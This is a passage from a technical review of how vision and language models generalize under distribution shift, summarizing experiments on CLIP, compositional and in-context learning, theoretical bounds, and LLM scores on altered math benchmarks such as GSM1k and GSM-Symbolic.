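| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
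| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP got fewer than half as many rendition images right as it did when trained on the random web sample. Replacing 13 million photographs with clear renditions restored all the lost accuracy, so the drop came from the missing renditions and not from the collages, stylized photos and other ambiguous images that the strict filter also removed. Even without renditions, CLIP got 17.8% right, far above random guessing among hundreds of classes, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings.

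Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between training on photographs and training on random web images, using 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on photographs was about 40% as accurate as the other on most of the cleaned rendition tests. Models trained on the same mixture of images also fell on a common line when plotted against ImageNet accuracy, which supports Fang and colleagues' assumption that the amount of data does not explain effective robustness.

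The photograph-trained models had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web data on shifted tests made of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. This part of CLIP's advantage therefore does not depend on training on renditions. It may still depend on having seen other test conditions during training, since the researchers did not remove photographs with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds.

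### Why most of the gain survived one removal and not the other

Removing close matches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by about five points, while removing all renditions cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half. These results are compatible because the first experiment left at least 12 million renditions in the training data, by a strict count. By the same count, a random sample of 57 million web images contains only about 4.5 million renditions, and this was enough for 39.6% accuracy.

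CLIP therefore seems to need drawings in its training data, but not drawings nearly identical to the test images. This may be because it learns what a dog looks like from photographs, learns from drawings of other things how artists simplify a subject, and combines the two. The 2023 paper raises this possibility but doesn't establish it, because its deletion rule may have left drawings of dogs in other poses or styles in the training data.

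In a further experiment from 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added increasing numbers of renditions to fixed sets of photographs. With more photographs, the model needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Broad pretraining thus made a new kind of image easier to learn, but the model still needed examples of it.

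### How accuracy rises with the number of examples

To study how many examples a model needs, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million images. Most of the concepts, such as goldfish or abbeys, come from existing tests. The researchers searched the captions for each concept's name, used an automatic tagger to find the concept in the images, and counted the image-caption pairs in which both matched. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

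Average performance rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose b is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 example images to 1,000 then raises accuracy by 10 points and takes 900 new images. Going from 100,000 to 1 million adds the same 10 points but takes 900,000. Each further 10 points requires ten times as many images, so the number needed grows exponentially with accuracy.

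This is a correlation, and rare concepts could be harder for other reasons. For example, a wormsnake is difficult to tell from similar snakes however many pictures a model has trained on. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests and retrained CLIP on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell substantially but still correlated with concept frequency. The correlation also held for models trained on 30 million artificially generated images with a different distribution of concepts. This second result makes it less likely that the correlation is peculiar to web data, but neither experiment varied the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same.

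More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, even though developers had collected the images in very different ways. Correlations between concept frequencies in different datasets ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Another large sample of the web will therefore mostly add examples of concepts that are already common.

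Udandarao and colleagues collected about 130,000 images of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, accuracy on the rare concepts rose 1.58 points for each additional point on ImageNet, which the researchers take as a sign that greater capacity is closing the gap. That interpretation may be too generous, since the similarly steep slope on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test was mostly a result of measuring accuracy in percentages.

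### New combinations of familiar attributes

A dataset can contain plenty of apples and melted things but hardly any melted apples. With many objects and attributes, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what any dataset can cover. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied whether image models handle combinations missing from their training data.

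Their images vary in two labeled attributes, such as color and shape, each with n possible values. Every value appears in k combinations during training. With four colors, four shapes and k = 2, for example, the network trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and must recognize both attributes in the other 8. The researchers gave the networks favorable conditions, even picking the best version of each by its score on the test combinations.

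With three values per attribute and k = 2, ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On combinations missing from training, their accuracy at recognizing colored handwritten digits fell by about 78%. Accuracy usually fell much less for one of the two attributes than for the other. For instance, the network could often still recognize an object's color when it could no longer recognize the object.

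More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to as many as 120,000 on two of the datasets, but accuracy on missing combinations remained 60% to 80% lower. However, they used k = 1, so each color appeared with only one shape. If every red object in training is a square, the images don't show whether the label "square" refers to the shape or the color, and more images of red squares don't help. The experiment confirms that more images can't replace missing combinations, but that result was almost inevitable with k = 1.

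Accuracy on combinations missing from training rose when the researchers increased the number of values per attribute and, separately, when they included more combinations of the same values. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. It reached 60% to 80% at moderate coverage and exceeded 90% on most datasets once training included more than three-quarters of the combinations.

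The successful networks represented the attributes in a simple way. The vector for a red square was close to the sum of one vector for red and another for square. When vectors add like this, three familiar combinations determine a fourth:

u(red circle) = u(red square) − u(blue square) + u(blue circle)

Blue and square cancel out on the right, leaving red and circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors add up exactly and are independent enough of each other, two combinations per value are enough to classify every other combination correctly. But the networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive vectors only after training on most of the combinations, when few new ones were left to recognize.

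Pretraining might provide this structure in advance. The researchers tested CLIP and DINO, a family of models pretrained on images without labels or captions, by training small classifiers on their vectors. All the pretrained models did better than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. With two combinations per value, the best of them recognized at least one attribute in each dataset with over 90% accuracy. CLIP was strongest on color and DINOv2 on shape. None was perfect, and all improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations, so pretraining reduced the need for varied examples of the task but did not eliminate it.

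### Language models with different pretraining data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for a linear trend in language models like the one in image classifiers. They used loss instead of accuracy, comparing each model's loss on general web text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text, so a lower loss is better.

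They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. The two losses generally followed a curve of this form:

L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Changing the model's size, giving it longer passages of text or adjusting the optimizer settings moved it along the curve but hardly changed the curve. Changing the tokenizer, which divides text into pieces, or the architecture had small effects. Only changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially.

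Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, illustrate the difference. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, while Mamba has a different architecture. C4 is a general collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is one filtered for educational content.

| Architecture | Pretraining data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
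| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models are equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the test questions. Most of this difference comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on academic subjects, where its loss is 2.24 and that of the model trained on C4 is 5.33. The C4 model is slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. Training on educational pages thus seems to have helped mainly on tests that resemble those pages.

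These are weaker tests of distribution shift than the image experiments. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, they had no matched in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, and nobody removed a kind of text from the training data to see what the model would do without it. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee useful skill. One Mamba model followed the curve closely on a set of science questions but never did better than guessing.

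### Functions outside the pretraining mixture

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. This looks like a way to handle tasks absent from training. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested it in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, using numbers instead of words so that they could specify exactly which tasks the model had seen.

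Their transformer receives pairs of an input x and an output f(x), followed by a new input, and predicts its output. Each training sequence uses a different function f from a known family. One model was trained on a mixture of two families of linear functions with 20 coefficients. In "dense" functions all the coefficients matter, and in "sparse" functions all but two are zero. After 16 examples, the model predicted about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, and close to the theoretical optimum. It had learned to identify the right family from the examples. A model trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, although both are linear.

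The mixed model also handled functions with three to seven nonzero coefficients, and its predictions for them fell between those of the two specialized models. This suggested that it might be able to combine what it had learned. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, then gave it examples from weighted sums of a line and a wave. It predicted reasonably when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but when both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not fit even the examples in the prompt.

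Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested sine waves with unusual frequencies. Almost all the training waves had frequencies between 0.01 and 5, with an average of 1. Predictions were good for common frequencies but worsened sharply for those that had hardly appeared in training. They conclude that in-context learning may depend more on the coverage of the pretraining data than on a general ability to work out new functions.

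### Step-by-step reasoning about unfamiliar operations

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, might help a model with new problems by breaking them into familiar parts. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that it works only on problems similar to the training data. They trained language models from scratch on two operations applied to strings of letters. Operation R replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Operation S moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem, the model applies two operations in a row and writes the intermediate string before its answer.

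The models got the whole solution right every time on pairs of operations from training. The next table gives the results for pairs missing from training, where RS means R followed by S.

| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Correct intermediate steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |
| SR | RS | 0% | 100% |

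Zhao and colleagues explain that the models used the most similar pair of operations they had learned. In the training data for the first row, R always followed S when S came first. A model that follows this pattern correctly turns APPLE into PPLEA, but then produces CCYRN instead of PLEAP. In the last two rows, the model applied the operations in the order it had learned. R and S give the same result in either order, so it reached the right answer through the wrong steps. These results are good evidence that a model can reach a wrong answer after writing correct steps, or a correct answer after writing incorrect ones.

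These results are weaker evidence about whether models can reason. There are only four possible pairs, and the rule "after S comes R" fits all the training data in the first row as well as the intended rule does. The researchers also report 0% for models that trained only on RR and then had to use S. But a model trained from scratch on R alone had no chance to learn what S means, so reasoning ability could not have helped. When the researchers added the missing material in fine-tuning, a share of about 0.015% was generally enough for the model to generalize quickly.

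### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

These researchers had to control all the training data, which limited the size of their experiments. The transformer that learned functions had 9.5 million parameters. Frontier models are vastly larger and train on far more varied material, so the results may not apply to them.

The doubt is fairly weak for images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, only seven times as many images as the largest rendition experiment used, and the relative gap held steady while the data grew fourteenfold. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scale, which is still a conjecture but a reasonable one.

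For language models, the extrapolation is much longer. LLaMA2 70B, already an old model, has about 170 times as many parameters as the models trained for the loss comparison. The 2025 paper calls an effect of larger size possible but unlikely, because none appeared in the range it tested. It also cites Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found that gradually deepening a network during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy on tests. The training method may therefore matter more than these experiments suggest, since they used only standard methods. Zhao and colleagues report that in hundreds of models, including fine-tuned ones of up to 14 billion parameters, the success of step-by-step reasoning depended on distance from the training data. Those models extend the range of sizes tested, but not to frontier scale.

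Some of the failures don't depend on model size. If every red object in training is a square, or S is always followed by R, a larger network trained on the same data has no more information about which rule people intended. A large pretrained model might have that information, because its other training data include red circles and procedures that repeat a step. In this respect, a model trained on only two operations is a poor substitute for one trained on much of the web.

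The small experiments suggest that this difference matters. Uselis and colleagues got better results on missing combinations by adding values and combinations to the training data, and broad pretraining adds both. A network trained on three pairs of operations failed on every new combination, but these findings give no reason to expect the same of a frontier model. They suggest it will have trouble where its training data contain nothing related, and even a very large dataset can lack a drawing style or an operation.

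## What theory says about when performance transfers

A theorem applies to every case that meets its assumptions, including models and shifts that researchers haven't tested. Its relevance to large models depends on whether they meet those assumptions.

### The classical distance bound

The classical result limits the gap between a model's in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to a distance d between the two distributions p and q:

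|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(p, q)

One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. "The model answers correctly" is an event, and its probability is the model's accuracy, so the model's accuracies on p and q can't differ by more than the total variation.

If a model has 90% ID accuracy and the distance is 0.4, its OOD accuracy can be anything from 50% to 100%. On a task with two equally common classes, 50% is no better than guessing. Many real shifts have distances larger than 0.4. Photographs and sketches, for example, hardly overlap in pixel space, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound allows any OOD accuracy from 0% to 100%.

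The bound holds for every model, including large ones. It is so loose because it must cover even a model whose errors all fall on the inputs that become more common after the shift. Sharper versions count only the differences that a given class of models can detect. But as Miller and colleagues point out, even these predict OOD accuracy precisely only when it is nearly equal to ID accuracy. In the measured linear trends, however, OOD accuracy is predictable even though it is clearly lower than ID accuracy.

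### A simple model that produces the linear trend

To get a straight line, Miller and colleagues make much more specific assumptions. There are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers from a normal distribution, centered on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of θ · x. The derivation goes as follows:

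1. For an input from class +1, the score θ · x has mean θ · μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
2. The classifier is right when this score is positive, which has probability Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The other class gives the same value by symmetry, so Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖).
3. The shift multiplies the class means by α and the noise by γ. It also moves the means by a distance β in a random direction Δ, so μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ.
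4. Putting the new values into step 2 gives Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + β(θ · Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).
5. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The quantity θ · Δ / ‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000, so the last term nearly vanishes.

This leaves a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier however it was trained. If α/γ is 0.8, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a rescaled accuracy of 1.28, which falls to 1.03 under the shift, equivalent to 85% accuracy. A classifier with 97% ID accuracy falls to 93%. In simulations, nearest-neighbor classifiers and other nonlinear models followed the same line, although the proof does not cover them.

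The model explains why the scores fall on a line, but it does not reproduce the line found for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. The model's line passes through zero, so every classifier should keep the same fraction of its rescaled accuracy. In the published CIFAR-10 scores, the strongest network kept 79% and the weakest classifier 58%. An exact match was unlikely because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and its images are not normally distributed.

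A change in the shape of the noise breaks the linear trend between accuracy before and after a shift. Suppose one classifier uses only feature A and another uses only feature B. Both features separate the classes equally well in training, but A varies on a scale ten times as large. If the shift adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, the classifier that uses B loses more accuracy, because the noise is larger relative to B's scale.

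| Feature used | Class means | Noise in training | ID accuracy | Noise after the shift | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±4 | 3 | 91% | 3.16 | 90% |
| B | ±0.4 | 0.3 | 91% | 1.04 | 65% |

The classifiers have the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracies, so no line can predict both. If the added noise had been ten times as strong on A as on B, both classifiers would have lost the same amount of accuracy. This is why most of the trend returned in the CIFAR-10 experiment when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images. Miller and colleagues also find that ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights, improves robustness in this setting, because a classifier needs large weights to use a feature like B.

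Broad pretraining violates the assumption in step 5 that the classifier is independent of Δ. If the pretraining data include sketches, they contain information about the direction from photographs to sketches. The last term can then be large and positive, which puts the model above the line. CLIP's results on renditions fit this account, since most of its advantage there disappeared when researchers removed renditions from its training data.

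### Why training settles on shortcuts

It is easy to explain why models use shortcuts when the intended cue is unreliable or hard to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models use them even when the intended cue is reliable and easy to learn. Typically, most cows in a set of pictures are on grass and most camels are on sand, and a model may use the background to tell them apart.

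The analysis covers only tasks that ought to be easy. The animal's shape always determines the label, and the mix of shapes stays the same everywhere. Within each class, the background is independent of the shape and has only two values in training. The classifier receives shape and background as separate inputs. A linear classifier could then get every picture right by giving the background a weight of zero.

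They found two reasons why it doesn't. One, which they call geometric skew, affects the max-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches this classifier if it runs long enough.

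On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, the weights of this classifier grew longer as the number of training examples increased, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases. Let ‖w_all‖ be the weight length needed to classify all the animals by shape, and ‖w_min‖ the length needed to classify only the minority (cows on sand and camels on grass) by shape. The minority is small, so ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖. A classifier can therefore keep its weights shorter by using the background for the majority and just enough shape to classify the minority.

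With r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ and the background coded as +1 or −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's weight w_b satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the background weight w_b is at least 0.6. Moving a cow with a score of 1 from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so the classifier labels it a camel. If r is 0.9, w_b is at most 0.11, so the classifier hardly uses the background.

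This also suggests why discarding majority examples helped Sagawa and colleagues' large networks, while giving minority examples more weight did not. Giving an example more weight is like repeating it, which doesn't change the boundary's distance from any example. Discarding majority examples shortens w_all, which removes the skew.

Geometric skew can lower accuracy even when the misleading feature is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues took a set of cat and dog photos and tinted most of them blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photos green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a difference between color channels.

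Statistical skew comes from how gradient descent works. Suppose shape and background are each a single number, +1 or −1, and they agree in 90% of the pictures. This data has no geometric skew, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent starts by moving each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background, so the classifier immediately gives the background a large weight.

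Later steps correct this very slowly because the gradients shrink as the classifier improves. The ratio of the background weight to the shape weight falls roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so the ratio at t = 1,000 doesn't halve until about t = 1,000,000.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which every image appeared once with each value of the misleading feature. They then repeated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Repeating examples did not change the data's geometry, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the misleading feature.

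Both theorems are about linear classifiers that can separate all their training examples. A large language model is not linear, and it usually goes through most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, without fitting all of it. Fine-tuning a model for many passes on a small dataset comes closer to the theorems' conditions. The theory therefore applies better to the shortcuts BERT learns when fine-tuned on sentence pairs than to what a model learns from the web.

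### How wrong labels can reverse the trend

In some datasets, out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels can cause this when the data also contain many irrelevant features.

In this theory, a few signal features determine the true label, and the shift changes only the irrelevant features. A classifier that used only the signal features would be unaffected. But some training labels are wrong, and the signal features can't account for them, so a classifier that fits all its training data has to memorize them using irrelevant features. It then makes errors when those features change.

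Suppose the classifier uses m irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against these weights, σ how random the shift is, and C the highest score the classifier gives to any example. If C is no more than τγm, an example with a positive score ends up on the wrong side with probability at least

1 − exp[ −m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) ]

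For example, let C = 10, τ = M = σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, so that each irrelevant feature lowers the score by 0.5 on average. The probability of an error is then at least 34% with 30 such features and more than 99.9% with 100.

More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels gives the model more of them to memorize. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with 300 features, only one of which mattered. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without wrong labels. They also raised OOD accuracy when all labels were right, but lowered it when some were wrong.

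The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images with a misleading link between region and label. The researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, far more noise than most real datasets have. Among networks that fitted every training label, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. The two rose together when the labels were clean. They also did so, though less closely, when networks did not fit all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

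Large models often don't fit their pretraining data perfectly, as the theory assumes they do, so the reversal is a more plausible danger in long fine-tuning on small, noisy datasets. The reversal also requires the shift to push against the learned weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a slight push is enough, but in the Gaussian model a random push becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. In their simulations, the positive trend returned as the shift became perpendicular to the weights.

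### What an agent must know to handle every shift

The results so far concern how accuracy changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned to cope with a wide range of shifts. They model the environment as a causal network, a diagram of which variables influence which others, with probabilities for each influence. A shift is an intervention that changes some of these variables, such as giving a drug to every patient in a hospital ward.

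Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its payoff. Classification meets this condition, but steering a robot does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so that some shifts require a different decision.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and makes the best decision under every possible mixture of local interventions, which are changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables.

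Under these conditions, an observer who knows the payoffs can reconstruct the causal network behind them from the agent's decisions alone, except in environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor has to label patients as infected or healthy without examining them and gets a point for each correct label. The best label is "infected" whenever the probability of infection is above 50%. An observer wants to know p, the infection rate among vaccinated people. She tells the doctor that a fraction q of the patients were deliberately infected and that the rest were vaccinated. The probability of infection is now q + (1 − q)p.

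The observer raises q until the doctor's answer changes. If this happens at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. She then replaces the vaccinated patients with unvaccinated ones, and the answer changes at q = 0.2, which gives an infection rate of 37.5%. She has now learned from the doctor's answers that the vaccine prevents infections. Richens and Everitt use many such questions to recover the whole network, including variables that the agent never observes.

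The agent can be imperfect. If its expected payoff is always within δ of the best possible, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed on 1,000 simulated environments that the reconstruction can work with imperfect agents. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such shift.

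The theorem does not show that training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn a causal model is not enough if the training data don't determine one. For example, data on how often symptoms and diseases occur together generally can't show which causes the other. If an agent needs to know the causal direction to handle a shift, more data of the same kind or a larger model won't help, but data from interventions or additional assumptions about the environment could.

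The theorem shows only that the agent's decisions carry the same information as the causal model. The agent need not contain anything like a readable diagram, since a giant table listing the best decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem.

For large models, the assumption most clearly in doubt is that they behave near-optimally under every local intervention. Nobody has shown this for a language model, and a model that handles only some shifts may have learned only part of the causal structure. An agent can also perform perfectly on a narrow task without knowing that structure. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result need not learn how its actions change the environment's state.

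### In-context learning on rare tasks

Other theoretical results concern in-context learning. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat pretraining data as a mixture in which task θ has probability π(θ). They assume that the trained model makes ideal use of this mixture. It starts from the pretraining probabilities, updates them with each example in the prompt and predicts accordingly. After T examples of the true task θ*, the main term in their bound on the error is proportional to

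log(1/π(θ*)) / T

The logarithm is 4.6 for a task that makes up one hundredth of the mixture and 13.8 for one that makes up one millionth, so the model needs about three times as many examples to reach the same bound on the rarer task. A rare task can still be learned, but if the mixture contains neither the task nor anything close to it, the error may persist however many examples the prompt contains. This fits the finding of Yadlowsky and colleagues that a small transformer trained on lines and sine waves separately failed on evenly mixed sums of the two.

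Transfer also depends on how quickly the pretraining distribution's probabilities fall off for unusual tasks. Suppose each task is a single number and the model has to learn one far from the average. If pretraining tasks follow a normal distribution, doubling the task's distance from the average from 5 to 10 makes the error term four times as large. Under a Student's t distribution, which gives extreme values much more probability, the term grows by only about 40%.

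However, a model needs more pretraining tasks to learn such a heavy-tailed mixture. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression problems and found that heavy-tailed task distributions gave lower errors under large shifts, while a normal distribution did better under small ones. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, give the most direct theoretical support for the view that scale brings robustness. They consider a transformer that learns regression functions from examples in its prompt and prove that

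excess error ≤ 4R · √[(χ² + 1) · E] + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the correct outputs. E is how far the model falls short of the ideal predictor on pretraining tasks, and B is the ideal predictor's error on the new tasks. χ² measures how much the mix of tasks has changed. If all the test tasks come from a part of the mixture that made up 1% of pretraining, χ² is 99 when the tasks keep their relative frequencies within that part, and larger when they don't.

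With a χ² of 99, the square root is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. Making E a hundred times smaller offsets this increase, and Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can make E as small as desired. The model then learns new tasks at the best possible rate despite the shift. In their simulations, errors with and without a shift were close.

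The guarantee requires every test task to fall within the range covered in pretraining. Outside that range, χ² is infinite, so the bound is useless. This condition is hard to check for large language models because nobody can write down the mixture of tasks in web text. A strange word problem may be a rare member of the mixture, which a better model could learn from a few examples, or it may lie outside the mixture. The theorem also doesn't specify how large the transformer must be, and actual models may fall well short of ideal prediction.

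Some errors under shift come from how a model uses its prompt. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study the attention temperature τ, which controls how strongly a transformer concentrates on particular parts of its input. For linear regression, they derive an error of the form a/τ² − b/τ + c, where a, b and c depend on the model and the new data. When a and b are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2a/b, so adjusting τ can remove some of the error caused by the shift without retraining.

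The proof covers a single simplified attention layer, whereas large models stack many layers with other components between them. Still, adjusting the temperature also improved the answers of two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, when the examples in the prompt were noisy. The best temperature depends on the new data, so a user has to know or estimate how the data has changed.

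## Language models on altered and unfamiliar problems

Nobody can list the tasks that a large language model's pretraining data cover. Researchers therefore take a kind of problem that a model has probably seen many times, change it so that it is less familiar but requires the same skill, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. If the skill carries over, the scores should be about equal.

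A lower score on the altered version can have other causes. The altered problem may be harder for everyone, it may need a longer answer than the test allows, or it may have no correct answer. How much we can conclude from a gap in scores depends on how well the researchers ruled out these causes.

### A new test written to match an old one

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school mathematics problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its test set has 1,319 of them. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. By mid-2024 the best models got more than 95% of the problems right, but the questions had been on the web for years, so the models might have trained on them.

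To find out how much this mattered, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a matching test, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced new problems without using language models, and for each one they were given three GSM8K examples and a required number of steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. They also discarded problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

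Two checks suggest that the tests are equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
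| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

For a model that gets about 75% right, differences of up to three points could be due to chance. Several small models lost more than that, and the largest drop was 8 points. The strongest models of the time showed no measurable drop. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorized answers.

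Memorization explains part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned that text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up information about the solutions from a second model that graded its reasoning steps during training.

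The strongest models might have done well because their developers removed the test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems even if they had not seen the originals. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. Mistral Large was Mistral's only model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

These scores are for models available up to July 2024. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so a newer model's score on it may no longer show how the model handles unseen questions.

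### Changed numbers and added clauses

Writing a new test by hand is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. They also made questions longer by adding clauses. If the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the answer becomes $24, and if bills over $10 also get 25% off, it becomes $18.

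A last variant adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
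|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

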